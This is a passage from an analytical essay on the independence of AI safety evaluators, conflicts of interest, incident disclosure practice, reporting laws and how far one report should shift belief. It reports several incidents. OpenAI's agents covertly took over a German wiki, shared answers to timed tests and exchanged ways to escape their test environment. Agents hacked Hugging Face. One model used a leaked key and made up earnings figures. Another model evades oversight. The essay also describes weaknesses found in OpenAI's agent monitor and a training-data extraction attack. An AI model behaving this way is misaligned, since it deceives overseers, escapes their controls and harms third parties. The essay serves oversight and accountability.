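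4. **No retaliation.** Companies should not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that will survive such conclusions.
5. **Access.** Evaluators should see what a company's own senior risk staff can see, apart from sensitive customer data.

The letter doesn't forbid a company from paying its evaluator a fixed fee. The Gujarat case suggests that this would be risky, because even an auditor on a fixed fee has a reason to report what the client wants if everybody knows which results win the next contract. The letter's demand for secure funding partly addresses this risk, but it doesn't specify who would provide the money.

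Anthropic wrote in its October announcement that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. As far as METR's disclosures show, it holds no equity in Anthropic and doesn't depend on it financially. It is less clear whether METR depends on Anthropic operationally, because it can't assess Anthropic's unreleased models unless Anthropic gives it access.

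### The risk of not being invited back

METR has admitted that worries about future access affected some of its judgment calls in the OpenAI report. METR faced similar pressure when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of that assessment, notes METR's warning that criticising redactions could affect its access to companies.

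Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment without METR's agreement. The September letter would allow narrower redactions. According to METR, Anthropic said its heavy redactions were meant to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a legitimate concern, but it applies to almost anything interesting about how a developer works. Bot Mutiny lists some of what METR saw but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

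Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, midway through and before METR had reached any conclusion. There may have been a good reason. But an evaluator can be candid about everything it examined and still leave a flattering picture if the company decides what it examines. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, gives an example from outside frontier AI in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The group warns that badly designed assessment can protect AI companies more than it protects people.

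Decent evidence suggests that METR does not simply tell Anthropic what it wants to hear. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) replied in May that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support this. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about using the model. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and one missing answer had been counted as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had been relying on that evidence alone.

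After METR's earlier criticism, Anthropic gave it more access in the autumn, and METR was critical again. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, said Anthropic's July models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

In both reviews, however, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low. In May, it supported this with other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR may well have been right both times. Still, these cases show that it will criticise Anthropic's reasoning, which does a company less harm than a finding that its model is too dangerous to use. Nobody has yet seen how METR or Anthropic would behave if METR made such a finding.

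Such a finding might not even have been publishable under one of METR's agreements. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. That is reassuring about this review but less so about reviews in general, because under such a veto the public would see only those that a company had let through. METR expected later work to be on different terms.

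Wanting access can, in principle, also give evaluators a reason to report alarming findings. A company will find it harder to exclude an evaluator known for such findings, since the public will wonder what the company is hiding. This is more plausible for METR after the Hugging Face report than for a small, little-known organisation.

### Job offers and former employers

In Bak-Coleman's most striking example, which he found in METR's own disclosures, a member of METR's Anthropic team was talking to Anthropic about a job. One question on AEF-1's checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor. METR correctly answered no, since the team member didn't yet have the job. But a person who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to annoy it, so the checklist doesn't cover a conflict of interest that most people would want to know about.

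METR did disclose it elsewhere in the report. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic made the person an offer, that the person declined, and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work. So the example counts against the checklist more than against METR, which disclosed more than the checklist's employment question required.

METR's conflict policy is in some ways stricter than that question. As quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), the policy has METR write down each potential conflict in full, along with what the person contributed, and then ask whether publishing all this would leave a reasonable outsider with "materially less trust in the assessment". On its website, METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest.

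It is debatable whether the job talks pass that test. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, so one member could have done a large share of the work. A reviewer can also catch a biased sentence more easily than a question that person chose not to ask in an interview. Declining the offer helps, though the person may have wanted the job for weeks before turning it down. METR could have taken the person off the project, but it would have lost much of a small team.

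Bak-Coleman gives two more examples of ties the checklist doesn't pick up:

- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people, and OpenAI credited him as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a report on AI and mental health by the evaluator Transluce, which tested GPT-4o.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, and METR credited him in a May 2026 report that evaluated OpenAI. His former job does not appear in that report's AEF-1 checklist.

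He doesn't show that either man's past affected a finding, and it isn't obvious which way any bias would run. A former employee may feel loyal to old colleagues or may have left because he disliked how the company worked. But these ties are easy to disclose, and scientific journals routinely ask authors to do so. *PNAS*, for instance, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 could require disclosure for a similar period without stopping anyone from doing evaluations.

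His example of a competitor's stake is more complicated. In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. An evaluator partly owned by a rival has a reason to be too harsh, whereas the usual worry is that evaluators are too lenient. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. The September letter appears stricter because its signatories object to ownership by frontier AI companies in general, though they didn't specify whether a small stake counts. Bak-Coleman found no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

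Personal relationships are harder to regulate. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Bak-Coleman likewise thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues.

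One such tie became a political issue. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended, which answers the charge that a board member's spouse was investigating the company. The reply doesn't cover when he and OpenAI began to discuss the post, which matters more if the worry is what the couple might have expected.

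AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. They have a point, because someone who has never trained a large model may not know what to ask for, and an evaluator that hired only people from outside the industry would probably miss a lot. That is a good argument for hiring former employees, but not for leaving them out of a checklist.

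### Donors, and effective altruism

An evaluator that refuses an AI company's money can still have financial ties to it, because the evaluator's donors can own shares in the company. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He compares this to a charity funded by oil investors that inspects oil companies. He charted the connections with extensive help from AI and asked readers to report mistakes, so the chart's individual links need checking.

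METR fits the pattern less directly. Gyges links it to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient funded the organisation that METR grew out of. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND, which Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits that he can't prove it.

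METR bans money from frontier companies' employees, but the ban doesn't mention the companies' investors. Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 has a similar gap because it lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Publishing large donors' stakes would be an easy improvement, at least where those stakes are known.

These donors' preferences are less clear. Someone with a large stake in Anthropic might prefer a lenient report. But many of the same people give money because they fear AI could cause a catastrophe, and they may be more willing to fund an evaluator that keeps finding signs of danger. Many belong to or sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has spent heavily on preventing AI disasters.

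Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies, and that critics have singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism. An evaluator captured by the industry would tend to understate the danger, while one captured by people who fear AI would tend to overstate it. The two complaints could both be partly true, since an evaluator could be lenient toward a particular company and still exaggerate the danger of AI in general. But a critic who makes both complaints ought to specify which findings are too lenient and which are too alarming.

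The proposed alternatives have conflicts too. The contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for paying clients, which brings back the problem from Gujarat. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. They would have every reason to look hard for faults, and an equally good reason to exaggerate them. (The executives who would prefer different evaluators are also the people whose companies the evaluators examine.)

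### An estimate that suited both sides

METR's main finding about Anthropic is a useful test because a bias towards the company and a bias towards finding danger would have pushed it in the same direction. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

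This finding would alarm someone who fears AI but please an investor. Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest such sale ever. The finding also supported Amodei's argument that the industry was moving fast enough to need slowing down. Neither Anthropic nor METR had an obvious reason to prefer a low number, though Anthropic might have worried that a high one would attract regulation.

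METR published the evidence for a lower number. According to Bot Mutiny, METR put the pace on Anthropic's own benchmark index at 1.9 times what it had been, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR wrote that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. It could have left most of this out if it had wanted only a headline.

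Outsiders still can't check why METR chose two instead of 1.4, because part of the reason is in the redacted evidence. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee, had argued against this kind of reliance in September, in a personal capacity. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, so companies make few claims that an auditor could cleanly verify. If she is right, evaluators' independence matters more than it would in a mature field, because readers who can't repeat the work have to trust whoever did it.

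### Whether companies act on the findings

In Gujarat, more honest audits led plants to pollute less. AI evaluators' work has had much less publicly visible effect so far. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers judged that 211 of the findings were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might matter for safety under the developers' own policies.

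Companies gave no specific public response to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the study's test for significant risk. A response counted only if the company announced a concrete step, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly connected it to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

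The 86% is probably too high an estimate of how often companies do nothing. The study counts a developer as not responding if it fixes a problem quietly or announces the fix without crediting the evaluator. Developers also had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026 before the study came out. The lead author, Stephen Casper, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, so he already favoured stronger terms for evaluators, though this doesn't affect the counts.

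A public response doesn't prove that the problem was fixed, either. METR and Redwood found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents, and Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its working systems. METR has not verified the patches, whereas the researchers in Gujarat could go back and measure the smoke.

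## What should an incident report disclose?

Readers of an incident report can seldom repeat the investigation. They can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence only if the report includes enough of it. In most of the cases so far, a few more sentences would have shown readers which part of the claim was weak.

### What a reader needs

| What to disclose | The failure it would expose | Example |
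|---|---|---|
| Evidence for each part of the claim | A well-documented attack makes a poorly supported culprit look more certain | Anthropic described how GTG-1002 used Claude, but published no indicators and no reason for blaming China |
| How the investigators selected their data | A search that misses whatever they didn't think to look for | OpenAI's first set of transcripts lacked about 70% of the relevant activity |
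| Alternatives considered, and what ruled them out | Analysts who tested only their favourite theory | Norse looked for resentful former employees of Sony and found some |
| Confidence in each finding | Certainty about a technical detail that readers take for certainty about the culprit | Kaspersky's "100% match" with Lazarus concerned a file header |
| Dates of the event, the first alert, the confirmation and the report | A company that sat on the news | OpenAI's agents on a German wiki, described below |
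| Redactions: how much, what kind, and whether the conclusions depend on them | Unfavourable facts removed as "secrets" | METR said that OpenAI had removed little of importance and that Anthropic had removed a lot |
| Funding and terms of access | A softened finding, or a question the company had ruled out | OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine |
| Corrections, with dates | A dead claim that people keep repeating | A 2025 survey still blamed jihadists for the TV5Monde attack |

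The first and fourth items work best together. A developer might write that it is nearly certain somebody used its model to attack 30 organisations, because it has the conversations. It might be fairly confident that the attackers were in a particular country, because they stopped work for a holiday that the report names. It might have only moderate confidence that a government sponsored them, because a private contractor would have left the same traces. A reader can then disagree with one of these judgments and still accept the others, which a single "high confidence" rating for the whole story doesn't allow.

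Besides listing the theories they rejected, the writers need to identify the evidence that fits their explanation but not the next most likely one, because a list alone isn't much use.

The organisation making the claim supplies all eight items, and a dishonest one could falsify them. Doing so would be riskier than giving a vague assurance, though, because employees, courts or leaked documents can contradict a specific date or number much more easily. A checklist also encourages narrow answers, as the job talks between Anthropic and a member of METR's team showed.

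Only the first two items regularly conflict with secrecy. A company can disclose its confidence, funding and corrections without helping an attacker or a competitor, so it needs a stronger reason to leave those out.

### Reasons for withholding evidence

Publishing evidence shows attackers how they were detected. If a developer reveals the exact pattern of requests that led it to a group of hackers, the next group will avoid that pattern. Mandiant accepted this drawback when it published its indicators for APT1. A report may also describe a trick that still works on the developer's model, which would give other attackers instructions for using it.

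Victims and users have a claim to privacy. The records of an AI-run attack can contain stolen passwords and customer files, and the same logs may include conversations from innocent people as well as criminals. Victims may also stop cooperating with investigators who embarrass them. Developers also have trade secrets to protect, since a transcript from a training run can reveal how a company trains its models.

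Lawyers will often advise silence to protect the company from legal action. In *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026), The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that 15 Republican state attorneys general had told OpenAI it may have broken the law when its systems hacked other companies, and had instructed it to keep its records. Anything OpenAI then published could have become evidence against it.

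These reasons justify withholding particular details, mostly for a limited time. A detection method needs less protection once attackers have changed tactics, and an editor can usually remove a victim's name without changing the finding. Trade secrecy is the hardest reason to assess because it can last for years and cover almost anything, and only the company knows whether it deleted a paragraph to protect valuable information or to avoid embarrassment.

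### Between publishing everything and saying nothing

A company can share indicators privately with people who can use them. Security teams already do this, and often mark documents using the Traffic Light Protocol, whose four labels range from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). Private sharing protects possible victims quickly, but it helps the public check the claim only if some recipients search their own records and report whether they found a match. Anthropic shared its GTG-1002 indicators this way, and nobody has publicly confirmed any of them.

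Another option is to let a trusted outsider read the evidence and publish a judgment. The outsider should be free to disagree in public and should list the evidence it saw, because "an independent expert reviewed our findings" could describe six days with the transcripts or an hour with a slide deck.

A company can also promise to publish later, on a fixed date. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, began a version of this in 2025. About a week after reporting a flaw to a program's maker, it announces which product is affected and when its disclosure deadline expires, but gives no technical details. A developer could go further and publish a cryptographic hash of its full report, a short string computed from the text. Changing even one letter of the report would produce a different string, so readers could later confirm that the company hadn't quietly improved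 its predictions or timeline, though the hash wouldn't show that the report is true.

The easiest option is to mark what is missing. Readers learn far more from a black bar labeled "two paragraphs, training methods" than from a text with those paragraphs cut without notice. Marking the gap helps most when an outsider also states whether the conclusions depend on the missing part, as METR did for OpenAI.

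### Deadlines for software flaws

After decades of argument about timing, people in software security have mostly settled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the program's maker privately, allows a fixed time for a repair, and then publishes even if no repair is ready. Without a deadline, the maker could delay both the repair and the publication indefinitely. Project Zero normally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. If the maker fixes the flaw within the 90 days, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes after 45 days.

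Researchers have applied the same custom to AI. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat one word forever, sometimes began printing passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on August 30 and waited 90 days before publishing.

They were following a custom from another field, since AI had no settled procedure of its own. Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed one with three parts:

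1. **A standard flaw report.** Researchers would record the system and version, when the problem occurred, which policy it violated and how to reproduce it, and would follow agreed rules while testing.
2. **Disclosure programmes at AI developers.** These would accept a broad range of flaws, beyond conventional security bugs, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules.
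3. **Shared infrastructure for passing reports on.** A trick that works on one company's model often works on others, so telling a single developer may leave most users exposed.

A bug in ordinary software usually has a definite fix, but retraining a model may only reduce how often it misbehaves, say from one conversation in fifty to one in a thousand. The developer and the researcher could then disagree in good faith about whether the flaw is fixed. A publication deadline still works in that case, but the record of how often the problem occurred becomes more important.

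A bigger limitation is that the proposal mainly helps with flaws that outsiders can find by using a model. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic began in the companies' own training and tests. Coordinated disclosure depends on a finder outside the company who can publish when a deadline passes. When a developer catches its own agents misbehaving, the developer is also the finder, and nobody else knows that a deadline should apply.

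### OpenAI and the German wiki

On September 4, 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety nonprofit, reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a German site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in ten years. The agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts there under more than 3,700 names, and about a thousand more on other sites. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (Riley, 2026) reports that the agents shared answers to timed web-search tasks, tried to predict the next questions and exchanged ways to escape their test environment. OpenAI confirmed on September 5 that the agents were its own.

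The first post dates from May 24, about seven weeks before the worst of the Hugging Face attack. A moderator noticed in June and began deleting pages, and the agents made backups. On June 21, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco started browsing the wiki the way a person would. The posting stopped the next day.

Those visits suggest, but don't prove, that somebody at OpenAI knew almost eleven weeks before the public did. An engineer who noticed something odd may not have told anyone senior. Reuters reported in *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident'* (The Express Tribune, 2026) that officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI hasn't said when it found out.

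The timing of the visits in June also hints that OpenAI found the episode before outsiders independently did in late August. This weakens one criticism in The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*, which argued that OpenAI's monitoring had missed the whole episode and that outsiders had found it with a search engine. The article's other criticism is better supported. OpenAI's launch material for a new model, Astra, acknowledged that the model sometimes tries to evade human oversight, but did not mention a concrete case of similar behaviour that OpenAI already knew about.

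OpenAI answered that it had historically treated misalignment, its term for models failing to follow human intentions, as a research question. It described such behaviour in research papers and in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. It had handled Hugging Face as a security breach and, by its own account, disclosed that one the next day. (It was presumably counting from when it identified its own agents, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days earlier.)

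This argument has some merit, because models misbehave constantly during training, and if a company announced every instance, the important ones would be hard to find. But DseWiki belonged to somebody else, and its moderator had to clean up after OpenAI's agents. The usual reasons for secrecy also seem weak here, since there was no attacker to tip off and the posts were already on a public website. OpenAI partly conceded the point, writing that misalignment had begun to cause "new types of real-world impact" and that its disclosure practices needed to expand.

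Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI denied any of its lawyers had pressured staff, but the employees had accused executives. Nolan also reports that Pat Ryan, a member of the US Congress, and Greg Casar asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer.

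The delay affected how people understood the July attack. In May, OpenAI's agents had been using a public website much like a secret message board, but METR's report of August 26 did not cover whether the July misbehaviour belonged to a wider pattern. For nine days, anyone who read the report could reasonably have thought that the agents had invented the idea in an unusual hacking test.

### OpenAI's new deadlines

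On September 16 OpenAI published a reporting framework and six more cases. In one, a model used a password-like key that someone had accidentally left on a public site, and made up earnings figures when it still couldn't find the real ones. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety staff then put it on one of three tracks:

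- cases that are ready for disclosure, which OpenAI will report within six business days;
- cases that need a minor investigation, within 12 business days;
- cases that need a larger investigation, which will take longer.

OpenAI may issue a notice before it finishes investigating, but it can delay details for security or legal reasons. Employees who think the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership if they are overruled.

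This is better than having no procedure. Its main weakness is that the slow track will generally cover complex cases involving third parties. Both the wiki and the Hugging Face attack involved third parties, so the short deadlines may apply mostly to incidents that harmed nobody outside OpenAI. OpenAI also decides which track a case belongs on, and the leaders who hear appeals may be the people who wanted to keep the incident quiet.

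Reports should give several dates, including when an incident happened and when the company discovered it. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six cases as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025, eleven months before the framework was published. Both can be right if OpenAI discovered that incident in the spring, and separate dates would let readers check whether it did.

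In the same post, OpenAI wrote that decisions about the future of AI development should rest on evidence that outsiders can "examine for themselves" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Not solved*). A prompt notice with no transcripts or other records would only begin to meet that standard.

### What the law requires

Four sets of rules could apply to incidents like these. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The other two are in the European Union's AI Act, which has one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and another for the most capable general-purpose models.

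| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | No, apart from an anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
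| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Not routinely; the office will publish an annual report |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; two for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The national market surveillance authority where it happened | No |
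| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice (most capable general-purpose models) | The same kinds of harm; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the code, two days for critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office | No |

The European deadlines for general-purpose models come from the code of practice, which is voluntary, although OpenAI has signed it. Nolan attributes them to Article 55, which sets no deadlines. Article 73 would probably not have covered the wiki or Hugging Face incidents, because it concerns high-risk systems in use and those incidents involved general-purpose models under test. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules.

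California's triggers leave out most of what happened in 2026. Two require a death or an injury. A third requires harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event. Only the trigger for deceptive models comes close to covering agents that evade their controls, and the developer is the first to judge whether the danger has materially increased. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that existing US transparency laws wouldn't cover events like the wiki takeover.

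The European reporting duty is broader but vague. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, and Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law covered the attack but may not cover future incidents. The wiki incident is a harder case because, as Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, it fits neither of the code's main categories, security breaches and serious harm.

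In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software library, in May and had looked for ways to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had performed harmless tasks there and that it couldn't confirm the rest. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed the company had filed no formal report. If OpenAI's account is right, there may have been nothing to report, but the company made that decision using evidence that only it has.

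Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported the wiki. Euractiv wrote on September 18 that it had not. But a Commission spokesman said on September 7 that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Nolan adds that the Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived. OpenAI may have filed it only after Reuters published the story, which would make both accounts roughly true. A public register listing only the company, date and type of each incident would settle the question without revealing secrets.

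The AI Office gained powers to enforce these rules in August 2026. By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other companies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, however.

### Do companies tell the truth about when they found out?

Deadlines that run from "discovery" or "awareness" give companies a reason to discover incidents late. US states have long required companies to disclose data breaches, and Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, looked for signs that companies shift the discovery date.

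The two University of Hong Kong researchers studied 250 serious cybersecurity incidents that companies disclosed between 2010 and 2021. They couldn't observe when managers actually learned of a breach, so they looked at when company insiders sold shares. Unusual selling just before the official discovery date would suggest that someone already knew. Insider sales rose sharply from ten trading days before that date to one day before, then returned to normal. Extra insider sales accompanied 24% of the incidents and averaged about $1 million.

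General market news doesn't seem to explain this. Lin and She matched each breached company with a similar one in the same industry that had never had an incident, and insiders at the breached companies still sold significantly more in those ten days. The sellers also avoided later losses of 4.8% over 180 days.

The 24% could be higher or lower than the share of companies that lied, because some insiders will have sold by coincidence, and companies whose managers knew but didn't trade aren't counted. "Discovery" is also ambiguous. A security team may see a strange alert on Monday and confirm a breach two weeks later, and a company that reports the second date could be choosing the more convenient definition without inventing anything. The insiders' sales are still good evidence that some people knew enough, early enough, to act on it.

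Suspicious companies tended to file near the end of the legal window and to describe their repairs in more detail, which fits a deliberate delay to prepare a better story. Misreporting was more likely when the breach was severe and when the company faced a deadline. A shorter deadline could therefore produce faster reports with less reliable dates, unless the law also requires companies to disclose the date of the first alert.

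Strong internal controls and a high risk of lawsuits made misreporting less likely. Lin and She count whistleblower programmes among these controls. SB 53 protects some AI company employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel, which may matter more than the 15-day limit. The share-sale test works only for companies whose insiders must report their trades. At a privately held developer, the employees who saw the first alert are best placed to contradict an official discovery date.

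## How far should one report change your mind?

How far a report should change your mind depends on how likely the organisation was to publish it if its claim is true, compared with how likely it was to publish it if the claim is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. When the ratio is 1, the report is not evidence for or against the claim. North Korea's denial that it robbed Binance in October 2026 comes close to this, since it would probably have denied the theft whether or not it was responsible.

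### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain state was behind an attack, and a vendor then accuses that state. The vendor would publish the accusation 60% of the time if it were true and 15% of the time if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4. These numbers are illustrative.

Of 1,000 such attacks, the state would carry out 300, and the vendor would accuse it in 180 of those. The vendor would also wrongly accuse it in 105 of the other 700. So 180 of the 285 accusations would be correct, and an accusation raises the chance that the state is guilty to 63%. The reader can get the same answer faster by starting with odds of 3 to 7 and multiplying by 4 to get 12 to 7.

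Now suppose the vendor gains from accusing this state and would do so 40% of the time even if the claim were false. The ratio falls to 1.5 and the chance of guilt rises only to 39%, though the two reports could be identical word for word.

| What the reader learns | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the state did it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 30% |
| A careful vendor accuses the state | 4 | 63% |
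| A vendor with an interest accuses the state | 1.5 | 39% |
| The careful vendor and an independent one both accuse it | 4, then 4 | 87% |
| The careful vendor accuses it and someone repeats the report | 4, then 1 | 63% |
| The careful vendor investigates and accuses nobody | 0.47 | 17% |

The last row shows that silence can be evidence of innocence. The careful vendor would stay silent 40% of the time if the state were guilty and 85% of the time if it weren't. But this holds only if the vendor would normally report such an operation, and American vendors hardly ever report American ones.

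Your initial estimate matters as much as the report. If an organisation is four times as likely to make a claim when it is true as when it is false, a claim you thought 5% likely rises to only 17%, and one you thought 70% likely rises to 90%. A claim that something is the first of its kind should usually start low. The organisation's record also limits how far one report can move you. If it would make a claim in one out of ten cases where the claim was false, it can be at most ten times as likely to make the claim when it is true, however confident the wording.

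Real vendors have no published accuracy rate, so a reader can only try several plausible values in place of the 15%. In this example, 15% makes the accusation probably true and 40% makes it probably false, so someone who can't choose between them shouldn't be confident either way. Each part of an incident claim also needs its own ratio. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, for example, deserves a much higher ratio for its claims about the hacking than for its claim about the sponsor.

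### When a second report adds something

The jump from 63% to 87% requires the second report to be independent. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out what that means. Suppose two sources, X and Y, both assert a claim H. Their combined likelihood ratio is

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

The part before the multiplication sign is the value of X's report alone, and the rest is what Y adds. If Y repeats everything X says, Y will agree whether H is true or false, so both of Y's probabilities are 1 and Y adds nothing.

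The same thing happens if Y repeats only 80% of what X says, but is no more likely to repeat the true claims than the false ones. The two probabilities are still equal, so they cancel out. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A newspaper that covers most of Anthropic's threat reports because they are newsworthy fits this description well.

Sources can also be partly independent. In the invented example, suppose a second vendor has read the first one's report before publishing. It would agree 80% of the time if the accusation were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The ratio of those rates is only 1.33, so its agreement raises the chance of guilt from 63% to 70%.

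Independent sources may still agree often, because two competent investigators will tend to reach the same true conclusion. The value of Y's agreement depends on whether Y might have caught X's mistake. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may have separate evidence, as The Intercept did when it matched a secret NSA manual to the Equation Group's tools. Or Y may examine X's reasons critically and look for things X overlooked. METR did this at OpenAI, so its report adds something even though METR had no evidence of its own from the incident.

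Readers often don't know how two sources are related. Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested to Goldman that people should assume sources are independent until they have a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because the same third person often influences people in the same field. His caution seems right for cyberattacks, where companies show one another their findings before publishing and base new attributions on old ones.

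*When experts disagree*, Coady's reply to Goldman, accepts that going by the number of experts who agree is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that his proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement could carry some information. If a journalist who has dropped unreliable sources in the past keeps reporting one vendor's claims, that is some evidence that the vendor is reliable, even if the journalist never checks the claim in question. But this evidence is mostly about the vendor, so a reader who already knows the vendor's record learns little from it.

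### Following marked files through the industry

In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) found a way to trace where security companies get their information. They wrote a harmless program that imitated malware for recording keystrokes, and sent a unique copy to each of 30 vendors. Whenever somebody ran a copy, it contacted a web domain the researchers controlled, using an address that encoded which vendor had received the original and some features of the machine running it. The program also left behind a second file containing this history. If another company ran that file, the address it contacted recorded the whole chain, up to five steps.

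Somebody analysed 20 of the 30 copies (67%), but only 17% of the vendors shared what they had extracted. Four "nexus" vendors collected and redistributed much of the material. The researchers recorded 1,033 runs, 507 of them from the copy they had given to a single platform.

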